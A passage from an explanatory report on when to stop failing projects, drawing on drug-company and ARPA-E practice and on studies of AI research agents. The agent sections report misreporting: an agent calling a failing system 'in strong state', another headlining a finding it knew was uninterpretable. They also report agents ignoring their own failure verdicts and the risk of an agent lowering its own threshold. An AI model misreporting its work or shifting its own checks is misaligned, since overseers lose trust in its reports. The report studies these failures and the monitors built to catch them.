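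Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, partly at the expense of shareholders, who could have invested the remaining cash elsewhere. Some of this persistence could still be rational, because a company with one drug has few other uses for its staff and equipment and so gives up little by making more attempts. But the link with cash supports Guedj and Scharfstein's conclusion. If companies had continued only because they lacked the money to start anything else, those with more cash should have been more willing to stop.

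### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca, a large drug company, changed its research strategy in 2011 after a period of poor results. Under its "5R" framework, the company considers five questions about each project.

| The five Rs | What the team has to establish |
|---|---|
| Right target | The molecule the drug acts on plays a part in the disease |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to work |
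| Right safety | The benefit justifies the side effects |
| Right patient | The team can identify the people most likely to benefit |
| Right commercial potential | The drug would be better than the alternatives doctors will have |

The company also tried to build a culture in which teams look for the truth about a drug instead of reasons to continue. Its research head, Mene Pangalos, described a good kill as one where the team can say "I've tested the hypothesis and it does or doesn't work", according to BioSpace's *Getting "Good Kills"*. By that standard, stopping a project after an experiment that could not have detected a benefit would be a bad kill.

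The share of AstraZeneca's candidate drugs that successfully completed phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better decisions about when to stop. The company made these changes after unusually bad years, when some recovery was likely anyway, and it had no comparison group that kept the old system.

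The mix of projects may also matter. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that new biology would be a better test.

A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. Suppose a company selects 100 candidates and four succeed. If it could rule out 79 of the failures beforehand, it would have four successes from 21 candidates, or 19%. It would save a lot of money but produce the same four drugs. If it used the savings to develop more good candidates, it would produce more, but you can't tell from the success rate alone whether it did.

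### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research, has supported more than 1,700 projects, according to the university association AAU (2026). Most public funders award a grant and then leave the researchers alone, but at ARPA-E a program director agrees on technical milestones with the researchers before they start and reviews progress every quarter.

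At ARPA-E, the program director rates a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a missed milestone leads to a discussion of the cause. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or remove it. If a team meets its targets easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted.

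Directors rarely used their power to end a project. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 completed projects (6%) ended early, but elsewhere they count only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%. Since 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, most of those that turned red did not end early. The next table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

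| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A rule that ended every project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped some that went on to recover. If projects are as likely to improve after a second red quarter as after a first, about a third of those stopped by the rule would have had a better rating the next quarter. The true recovery rate is uncertain because the table leaves out projects once they end, which makes recovery look more common than it would have been among all red projects. A rating can also improve because the director made the milestone easier.

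Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff changed ongoing projects. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than other projects that ended up at a similar size. This suggests that staff chose weaker projects to cut, though the cuts may also have made results less likely.

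Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management works well with a high tolerance for risk at the start. A funder that can stop a risky project early loses less if it fails, so it can afford to start more of them. ARPA-E seems to take such risks. About half of its projects would not have received money if the agency had funded only the applications with the highest reviewer scores.

ARPA-E's data also provide evidence on whether projects are easier to stop under a new director. Program directors serve for about three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. If personal commitment were keeping bad projects alive, as in Staw's experiment, new directors should have ended more of them. The National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and early termination, but with only 25 terminations, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

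### The case against strict killing

Some projects succeed after their owners have abandoned them. In 2011 AstraZeneca dropped its plans for phase III trials of olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, because it did not expect the drug to extend patients' lives. Ledermann and colleagues then split the phase II results by patients' genes. Among patients with a BRCA mutation, the median time before the cancer got worse was 11.2 months with olaparib and 4.3 months with a placebo. AstraZeneca restarted development, and regulators approved the drug in December 2014.

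*Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) tells a more extreme story about an oil search in Libya. After seven years without success, the drillers were ordered to stop and come home. The rig superintendent drilled ten more feet for luck and found one of the world's largest oil fields.

Such cases show that good projects do get killed, but not how often, because people rarely tell stories about rigs that drilled another ten feet and found no oil. The two cases also support different lessons. Drilling ten more feet cost almost nothing compared with the value of an oil field, so even a tiny chance of success could justify it, but the discovery is not a reason to drill for another seven years. Olaparib recovered because someone looked at the existing data in a new way, which a company can do after it has stopped paying for trials.

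Strict criteria may also prevent lucky discoveries. Nicholls (2018), in *What goes up…*, cites an estimate that 24% of the drugs on the market owed something to chance, and worries that companies such as AstraZeneca have reduced their opportunities for such discoveries by targeting research more tightly. However, a company can drop a drug's original purpose and still follow up an unexpected effect. Viagra began as a treatment for heart disease and became successful as a treatment for erectile dysfunction. The company needs a way to notice and record such effects before the project closes.

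People who know they will have to meet a criterion may also choose work that is sure to meet it. A team could promise to finish the easy part of a project by March and pass its review without learning anything about the hard part. The economist Gustavo Manso argues that strict termination suits research that improves a known technology, while the search for something new needs tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon.

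*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, with similarly accomplished life scientists on standard government grants. The Howard Hughes researchers produced influential papers at a much higher rate. The two kinds of funding also differ in other ways, including how long they last, so tolerance for failure may explain only part of the gap.

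The further scientists move from their previous subjects, the less impact their new work tends to have. Hill, Yin and colleagues found this "pivot penalty" in a study of millions of papers and patents, and report that it has grown over five decades (*The pivot penalty in research*, *Nature*, 2025). For papers, they measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before.

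Scientists who move may differ from those who stay, so the team also looked at moves encouraged by outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and still found the penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the work under its earlier title, still raises other explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and the time it takes for a move's benefits to appear.

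The pivot penalty is not evidence that a scientist should stay with a failing project, because the right comparison is with what they would have achieved by staying, which may have been nothing. It is better evidence for making a small change of direction. A scientist who drops a method but keeps the question can still use most of what they know.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful practices for agents don't depend on human motives. An agent benefits as much as a company from a numerical threshold, a fixed decision date and an early test, using few resources, of the part most likely to fail. It also needs to tell whether an idea is bad or only the version it tried. Novartis' *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* describes an inhaled drug that caused lung inflammation in early tests. The team asked whether the harm came from acting on the intended target,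 in which case other drugs for that target might cause it too. Otherwise, a different molecule might avoid it.

Other practices address problems that agents don't have in the same form. An agent has no salary, reputation or share price to protect, so it doesn't need reassurance that ending a project won't hurt its career. Training that rewarded only finished results could still give it a similar incentive to continue a failing project. An agent assigned to a single idea may also persist too long because, like the small drug companies with only one drug, it has no alternative to turn to. A laboratory can avoid this by having one controller divide the compute among several ideas.

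Copying a model makes independent review much cheaper. A laboratory can give the results to a fresh copy that has never seen the transcript, whereas ARPA-E has to hire a new director. The search experiments, in which models judged results better without the history behind them, are stronger evidence that this would help than ARPA-E's record is. But a copy has the same knowledge and blind spots as the original, so it could not have supplied the expertise Foghorn got from its refinery engineer unless the original already had it.

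Agents can also be quicker to kill projects, because stopping is easier for them to reverse. When a drug company ends a project, the team disperses and the patents get closer to expiring. An agent can save its code, data and settings and resume months later with little extra work, but this only helps if someone looks at the saved work again. The panel behind the ARPA-E assessment urged the agency to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it had terminated, according to Physics Today. An agent could record such lessons automatically in a log, and another agent could search the log whenever a new method or result made an old idea worth retesting.

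It is unclear whether a pivot penalty applies to agents. A language model is trained on text from almost every field, so a distant subject may be more familiar to it than to a specialist. An agent that switched would still lose the working code and knowledge of settings it had built up on the old problem.

A written criterion may bind an agent even less than it binds people. Foghorn's team had to face colleagues who had agreed to the $5 limit. Unless someone else or the scaffold enforces the limit, an agent that writes one in its own notes may lose sight of it hundreds of steps later, or decide that the latest result is a special case. The agent should be allowed to propose changes, since ARPA-E's directors often had good reasons to revise a milestone, but it should have to do so before it sees the result to be judged. Otherwise, an agent that scores 71.2% against a threshold of 72% could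 lower the threshold to 71% just to continue.

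## Do research agents quit too late or too early?

Researchers who examined long agent runs in 2026 found that agents both persisted too long and gave up too early, often in the same project. There is good evidence that agents reject hypotheses too early, though with important exceptions. The evidence that they abandon projects too late is much weaker, partly because several of the agents had no way to abandon one.

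### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions whose answers were not yet online. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written the paper then graded the result as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and web access.

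One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one separately by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, which can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their training data. The alarm had to use the model's internal workings to distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones.

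The personality paper got 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the alarm paper got 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

The personality agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of one method gave some positive results, and disregarded the other two. It had aimed to show that the traits would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. Much later, it compared its method with a rival method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

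The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before its original deadline, but never changed course again. Instead it wrote a paper to argue that no alarm of this kind could exist, and took the paper through ten rounds of review and revision.

The team had tried to prevent this. In pilot runs the agents had explored too little, so the team told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent, a separate model instance working for the main one, judged the exploration sufficient. The agents also had a subagent that reviewed each draft without seeing how they produced it. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have asked a subagent with an empty context to start again, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half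 of their model budget unspent.

### Were the rejected ideas any good?

Kirgis and colleagues criticise the agents for rejecting reasonable hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and weak experiments. Such rejections can prove little. Suppose each of the alarm agent's six approaches had an independent 20% chance of working, and each quick test had a 30% chance of detecting an approach that worked. After six failures, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one approach worked. If the tests had a 90% chance of detecting a working approach, the chance would be 14%. Six quick failures may be a good reason to look elsewhere, but they don't show that nothing can work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

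Yet Nguyen also wrote, from experience in the field, that the signals the agent rejected really don't work. More careful tests of the same six ideas would therefore probably have wasted compute, and the agent's more serious mistake was to stop looking for new ones.

The personality agent is a better example of premature abandonment. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought it failed to produce wider changes in behaviour largely because its training datasets were small and poorly justified. Such changes are hard to produce even under good conditions, and a stronger experiment might have supported the claim the agent abandoned. Both agents rejected hypotheses quickly, but this one probably needed better experiments, while the other needed more ideas.

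### What the shadow evaluations leave open

The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. For most of that time, it moved between hypotheses, and it began a larger test of one only after most of the money was gone. Like the Opus agent, it ran underpowered experiments and ended with a negative result that added little. But it found real data with the kind of shift the alarm was meant to detect, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

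Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the repeat reproduced nearly all the original failures. But the Opus agents settled on an approach too early, while the GPT-5.6 agent settled on one too late to test it properly. The repeat also can't show whether GPT-5.6 would have quit, because the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left.

The study included only five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. Ten of the 12 colleagues they surveyed beforehand expected the agents to take shortcuts. The team published the reviews and most of the run records so that others can check its interpretation.

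A bug in the scaffold also forced 14 session resets in the alarm run and five in the personality run, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. The team doubts that the resets mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference. Still, they may have made it harder for the alarm agent to reconsider its work from the first day.

The task required a paper, which is the evaluation's biggest limitation on the question of quitting. An agent that judged its question hopeless could not say so and return the money. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have pushed the alarm agent towards a negative-results paper. Their evaluation is therefore evidence that agents fail to redesign a project, but it did not test whether they would abandon one.

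It is also unclear whether the agents stopped too early. The team counts the unspent budget as a failure, and notes that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected its work again. But the team also believes that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults. If so, stopping was sensible for an agent that was never going to change its approach, and the unspent budget was a loss only because the agent could have used it to try something new.

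### Ten weeks with a vision transformer

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent for much longer. Over about ten weeks, it ran roughly 100 experiments, using 2,400 GPU-hours, to improve a vision transformer, a type of neural network that recognises images. Most vision transformers compare different parts of an image, but this one could compare only channels, the separate features that the network computes across the whole image. The agent therefore could not simply copy a published recipe. It kept each change that beat the best result so far and reverted the others.

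In the first phase, accuracy on a small set of test images called CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 95.1%. The first hypothesis added 21.4 of those 25.4 points.

| Hypotheses | Changes kept | Average gain from a kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

The last 29 experiments together added only about one point. Some of those small gains may have been luck, since 0.17 points is 17 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set.

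The agent had enough information to notice that its approach had stopped working. After hypothesis 30, the last change it kept in this phase, it ran 12 experiments in a row without an improvement. In the 17 experiments before that, it had kept six changes, or 35%. If that rate had continued, the chance of 12 straight failures would have been about 0.5%. The chance was already below 5% after seven failures, but the agent kept proposing changes to settings.

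People ended the plateau by giving the agent access to research papers, allowing it to change the model's code and telling it to base its hypotheses on the literature. The share of experiments that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy reached 96.6%. Safdar and Saadeldin cannot say which change helped because all three were made together.

The recovery was also fairly modest. The 25 experiments after the change gained an average of 0.06 points each, compared with 0.035 on the plateau. Together they removed about 30% of the remaining errors, a useful improvement at that level of accuracy. But the recovery is weak evidence that the agent should have changed course much sooner, because nobody knows what another 25 experiments with settings would have achieved.

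### Did the keep-or-revert rule cause the plateau?

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that the agent was cautious mainly because of its rule for keeping changes. The rule amounts to hill climbing, which accepts any step that improves the result and rejects all others. This kind of search can get stuck because reaching a better result may require accepting a worse one first.

Suppose a new design is half a point less accurate than the old one at first, but a full point more accurate once the agent retunes two settings. Under the rule, the agent reverts the design before it can retune them. The agent also can't keep two promising designs side by side, return to an earlier version, or combine two changes that fail separately but work together. Such combinations do occur, as Fable 5 found in the nanoGPT speedrun.

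The main evidence for the argument is that the agent behaved very differently after the intervention, although the model had not changed. This is good evidence that instructions and permissions matter, but we can learn little from it about the keep-or-revert rule, which did not change either. The rule also determines only which changes survive, so an agent could follow it and still propose a radical redesign every time.

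In the final phase, the agent had explicit instructions to propose bold structural hypotheses. It moved to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and kept only two of 18 changes, for a total gain of 0.26 points. After the second of these, it tried five narrow variations on the same component, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly recognised the problem in its notes. In one, it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same component. Its sixth attempt used a different mechanism, which also failed, and the researchers ended the project.

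Safdar and Saadeldin attribute part of this behaviour to the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several cautious proposals in a row even when it was free to try another bold one. They studied only one run, and they describe their separation of the rule's effect from the model's as qualitative. Comparing several rules on the same problem would distinguish the two effects much more clearly.

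As in the shadow evaluations, the evidence shows that the agent failed to change its approach, but the agent could not have decided to abandon the project. Its written procedure ended every round with an instruction to return to the beginning.

### Both errors in ResearchGym

Agents sometimes make opposite errors for the same reason. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers from 2025 AI conferences and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring code. An agent based on GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the strongest older one. It attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per attempt.

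The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the withheld method. In most of the others, it made little progress after about nine hours.

In a version of the test that let the agent run several jobs in parallel, it started three training runs, saw that their logs were empty, and assumed they had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero. In another run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m., and the agent checked it at least six times over the next eight hours. It noticed that the time of the last entry was stuck, but decided that the output was probably just delayed.

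Both the agent that quit too early and the one that persisted too long lacked a reliable way to tell whether a job was making progress. A counter of completed training steps might have prevented both mistakes. Telling agents to be more patient would have helped the first agent but hurt the second.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also list "overconfidence in weak hypotheses" as a recurring failure in which an agent commits to a method without basic checks. They don't report how often it happened. In one example, an agent was training a simulated robot with the help of artificial data from a second model, but the second model never produced any. The agent wrote that its system was "in strong state" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. It attributed poor results to settings or short training and kept working on the system.

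The researchers had told the agent in that run the main idea of the withheld method. They gave agents such hints on all five tasks, but no agent beat the strongest older method. The original papers had shown that these ideas work, so agents that dropped an idea as soon as their own version failed would have wrongly rejected all five.

Continuing a stalled run brought little benefit. The researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but these runs generally didn't improve further. Starting again may have been a better use of the money. On a scale where 1 matches the original paper, the average run scored 0.39 and the best of three scored 0.76. The best of three always scores at least as high as the average, but the gain is real when the scoring code can identify the best run. Most of the gain came from avoiding runs that went badly wrong, since four of the five best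 runs still fell short of the strongest older method.

But restarting did not produce new ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task and found the same basic recipe in all of them, under different names.

### How common is each error?

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* is the largest attempt to count these errors. It covers 800 runs, with eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempting 100 research tasks. An AI judge read each run's report, code, data and logs and looked for 45 kinds of failure. For each failure listed, the table gives the share of runs in which the judge considered it established, and the share when doubtful or qualified cases are included.

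| Failure | Established | With qualified cases |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up at the first practical difficulty | 16% | 30% |
| Persisting on a dead end | 20% | 31% |
| Adjusting minor settings instead of widening the search | 12% | 27% |
| Staying within a narrow range of hypotheses | 23% | 62% |
| Finding a serious flaw but not fixing it | 83% | 86% |

Early termination and persistence on a dead end were about equally common. They are also a poor measure of how agents treat research ideas, because their definitions include cases where the agent wasn't weighing evidence about a hypothesis. In the paper's example of early termination, an agent wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and waited for instructions, within about a minute. It seems to have misunderstood the task. In the example of persistence, an agent kept trying to load a large scanned document as images until the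 run crashed.

The judge found confirmation bias in 32% of runs, meaning that the agent focused on favourable data and ignored failed checks. This may be the closest category to overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which has no separate rate.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the judge normally had to find at least 28 problems in a run, and software sent back any analysis with too few. The judge agreed well overall with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers are less confident in categories that depend on an agent's reasoning, including all five in the table. They also warn that limits on time and model usage may have caused some of the early endings.

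Even with that caution, the last row is remarkable. In one run, an agent found that a simple forecasting model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. It then realised that the network had barely learned anything and called the finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have taken little effort, but the agent instead put the 22.4% figure in the opening of its report.

The vision-transformer agent also wrote that it should change direction but didn't, and the agents in the shadow evaluations received repeated rejections without starting over. In all these cases, the agent's record already contained a correct verdict that the approach was failing. More evidence would probably not have helped, because the agent was not acting on the evidence it had.

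*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* traces this to the models because the same failures occurred in all eight combinations. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. All eight also followed the same six stages, with self-review at the end. An agent that finds a flaw just before submitting has less opportunity to fix it than one that finds it halfway through. The paper leaves open whether a different scaffold could solve the problem.

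### Hypotheses too early and projects too late?

One run in the diagnosis closely matches the first part of this description. The agent's score was its average result on six problems. On one of them it was far behind the reference method, at −12.1. It correctly identified this problem as the most important, made one unsuccessful attempt to improve the result, and concluded that the data were too limited. It then returned to a problem on which it was already ahead and raised that result from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by 0.07. Closing half the gap on the neglected problem would have improved the average by about 1.

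The agent may have been right about the data, but one attempt was weak evidence for abandoning the most valuable part of the project. The alarm agent made a similar choice when it rejected six approaches in 14 hours and spent the remaining days polishing its paper.

Other agents held on to hypotheses for too long. The agent with the simulated robot kept trusting a method that had produced nothing, and the vision-transformer agent tried five variations on one component after its last success. The personality agent hastily rejected one claim, but it also accepted a method after only one encouraging test.

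Many of these cases are better described as agents giving too much weight to the first result. They drop an idea if it fails its first test, but if it shows some promise, they build on it long after the improvements have stopped. This would explain why the personality agent ignored two of its three methods and why the agent with six problems went back to one it was already winning. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResearchGym, where agents tended to find one approach that ran and then keep patching it. But this explanation comes from a handful of cases, and it doesn't fit all of them. The simulated robot never showed any promise, and GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its budget moving between hypotheses.

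The idea that agents abandon projects too late has even less support. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to deliver a paper, and the vision-transformer agent had no instruction allowing it to stop. When agents can decide when to end a run, they often stop with time left. Kirgis and colleagues cite a benchmark in which people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it finished before its time was up. Stopping early may have been right in some of these runs, but few studies check what the remaining time would have achieved.

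Agents can also harm a project by redesigning it too often. In another run from the diagnosis, an agent built a simulation of how archives could process documents with AI and got a usable result. It then decided that its measure of success was flawed and built a second simulation, which was too slow. The run ended while the agent was simplifying the second simulation, and it never submitted anything.

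The evidence supports a narrower claim, that agents often reject individual ideas on weak evidence and rarely reconsider the general approach that produced them.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and hasty rejection may be the easier problem for stronger models to overcome. In the speedrun, once the rest of the recipe had changed, stronger models such as Opus 5 returned to ideas they had rejected. The vision-transformer agent also did this after people told it to retune its training for a harder set of images, and two techniques it had rejected on CIFAR-10 then improved its results. But in both examples, the agent could check a score after every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with models that include Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would test whether stronger models also reconsider their approach without such a score.

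## Which rules and supervisors improve the decision?

When an agent records a fatal flaw and continues anyway, a person or another system may have to act on it. Developers have handed parts of the decision to fixed rules, separate models and written commitments. These differ in who or what decides, what information it uses and what it has the power to do. The decider's power matters as much as its judgment. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the reviewing subagent kept rejecting the drafts but could not make the agents start again.

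### Choosing the next step after each round

The simplest rule depends only on the remaining budget. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, the strategist, proposes experiments. The strategist is instructed to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remain, focus on promising directions between 20 and 10, and only refine the best results below 10. It stops at zero. Growing more selective makes sense because a new line opened late has little time to produce results. But these instructions give the strategist no reason to stop earlier, so it could use the whole budget on a hopeless question.

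*PrimeScientist* (2026) also accounts for the tokens spent on planning. Its policy chooses which direction to pursue and whether to draw up a new plan or carry out an existing one. Planning and execution share one token budget, so an agent that keeps brainstorming has fewer tokens left for experiments.

BRED makes the choice based on results, but coded limits restrict how long it may extend a failing solution and how soon it may stop. Wang and colleagues report four runs, including the forecasting run described earlier, each with a budget of ten rounds.

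| Task | Longest stretch without improvement | Best result before that stretch | Final result | Rounds unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (error) | 3 rounds | 0.4382 | 0.4172 | 2 |
| Sentiment of sentences (accuracy) | 4 rounds | 94.95% | 95.07% | 1 |
| Image classification (accuracy) | 4 rounds | 83.91% | 84.63% | 0 |
| Detecting depression from speech (F1 score) | 4 rounds | 0.599 | 0.602 | 1 |

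A rule of quitting after four rounds without progress would have ended three of these runs before their final gains. Two of those gains were negligible. The rise in sentiment accuracy came from classifying one more sentence correctly out of 872.

The image classifier's gain was larger. The controller had just opened three new lines in a row without success when the run entered its last three rounds. The code allowed only refining or stopping in those rounds, and the controller went back to its best solution and improved it twice. The limit may therefore have helped here, although the controller might have gone back without it. Such a limit can also shut out a promising late idea.

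These runs contain very little evidence about stopping itself. The controller stopped early in three of them, saving four of the 40 rounds. Each time, it was already in the closing phase, where it could only stop or keep refining.

Varying how much history the controller reads doesn't isolate the effect of deciding when to stop either. As in forecasting, more history went with better results in image classification, where accuracy rose from 83.71% with no history to 84.01% with one round and 84.63% with the full record. The record could have helped the controller choose a starting point or avoid repeating itself, as well as decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues report one result per setting, all with the same controller model. The component that generates ideas read the full log in every setting, so the comparison may understate the value of the record.

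One questionable instruction has the controller treat code that repeatedly fails to run as evidence that a line of inquiry isn't feasible. In the depression project, two consecutive rounds produced ten candidates and no valid results. A laboratory may be right to give up on code that never runs, but it should then log the idea as untested.

### Rules that keep an agent going

Agents without a score to guide them can leave a hard question for an easier one and rationalize the switch by deciding that the easier one matters. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to prevent this in Station, an environment where six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives an update and gives one response.

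One agent becomes the Supervisor and can no longer run experiments. Each of the others must send it a research proposal and promise to stay with that direction for at least 60 ticks. An agent that meets bugs or negative results can ask to change direction, but the Supervisor has instructions to refuse unless the work has become impossible, such as when an essential software package is missing. Otherwise, the agent has to debug, investigate further or try another method within the same direction. The Supervisor may not suggest directions.

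Station also has a procedure called Meta Reflection, in which each agent pauses every 50 ticks while the model GPT-5.5 takes its place and reviews its work as an outside expert. Station picks the review topic at random from 11 options. Only one directly covers whether the agent is switching direction after a few unexplained failures or is stuck on a futile approach, and it includes a request for a policy on when to pivot.

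Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions of three published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many the agents rediscovered. One of the papers asks whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. On that question, Station recovered 75.8% of the findings. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, it recovered 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. The largest loss was in findings that required an agent to build on its own earlier results.

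This is fairly good evidence that the two mechanisms help together, though it comes from three runs of each version on one task and can't show which mechanism mattered. Du and Chung report that agents deepened or checked their existing direction after 71.7% of 92 reflections. However, they give no matching figure for agents that did not reflect, and the Supervisor would have refused most of the alternatives anyway.

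The test also favours persistence because each question came from a successful paper, so the agents always had findings to discover. A 60-tick commitment would look worse on questions that lead nowhere. Even on the planning task, many agents committed to minor matters. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 proposals outside its findings and scored 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The Supervisor could not object because its job was to enforce commitments, not to judge their value.

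No one in Station decided when the whole run should end. Across the three tasks, Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300. The last 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points, though the agents may have made other discoveries that this measure doesn't count.

The Supervisor acts when an agent asks to leave a direction. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a system that can act after an agent has stopped. A program called the monitor launches the agent and controls its terminal. When an evaluation has finished and the result files have stopped changing, the monitor sends a summary to a judge, a separate instance of the same model. The monitor can then stay silent, send a correction or reopen the run, based on the judge's advice.

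Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that no prompt can replace this, because a prompt has no effect once the agent has ended its run. They first added a paragraph that encouraged the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined ideas sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass.

The agent's task was to improve how an ecosystem model predicts the area burned by fires. In one run, the monitor rejected the agent's decision to stop and made it test combinations it had skipped, but the agent still recommended the original model. In another, the monitor kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose advantage was within the noise. The extra work in the first run produced a better-tested negative result, but neither example shows that such work found a better model. Restarting an agent whenever budget remains, as the scaffold did with GPT-5.6 Sol, is cruder because it doesn't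 depend on whether anything important is missing.

The clearest case is a choice of which of two versions of one mechanism to keep. They scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. The judge rejected the higher-scoring version because it reduced accuracy in boreal forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. A judge that used only the average would have missed this. An average can also hide a group of cases in which a failing idea works, as happened with olaparib before researchers separated patients by their genes. Srinivasan and Paragiri present the forest case as a single clean example and leave how often the monitor changes an outcome to later work.

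### Checks that end work sooner

Ending individual training runs is an easier problem, and the evidence for automating it is better. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for good settings for reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards. Every 15 minutes, a checking model compares the current run's scores with those of the best completed run and decides whether to continue. Its instructions are to continue when in doubt, never to stop before the tenth training step, and to consider how fast a run is improving as well as its current score. A run that starts slowly but then improves quickly can therefore continue.

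The checker ended 36 of 58 runs early (62.1%), which Fang and colleagues estimate saved 40–60% of the compute. On a task about scientific papers, the ten runs it ended used about 170 GPU-hours each, while the six it did not end used about 830 each.

On a music-theory task, the team also ran the search without the checker. Accuracy was 82.8%, against 82.2% with the checker, but the search was only 0.29 times as efficient. The checker therefore seems to have saved a lot of compute without much harm to the result. Because nobody finished the runs it ended, we don't know how many would have caught up. When Fang and colleagues removed the system's plots and left only the text summaries, accuracy was about the same but efficiency fell to 0.6 times the original.

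Stopping a run by mistake does limited damage here. The checker ended the run that produced the best result on the music task, but the system had already saved that run's best version, so the stop lost only what further training might have added.

### Predictions that an agent cannot rewrite

The checker compares a run with an existing result. In many experiments, though, the only standard is what the agent expected, and the agent can change its account of that afterwards. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used experiment cards to prevent this in a project on simulated four-legged robots that navigate around obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent writes down why it is worth running, what result it expects and what would disprove that prediction. The system locks these entries when the experiment starts. Agents later add the score, an explanation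 and the next open question to the card.

In one case, the prediction on the card was a gain of at least three points, but the change improved the score by 2.6, so the agents recorded the prediction as false. They judged the prediction false in 39 of 54 completed experiments across two versions of the project. A gain of 2.6 points may still be useful, so someone has to decide what to do with the code even when the prediction was wrong.

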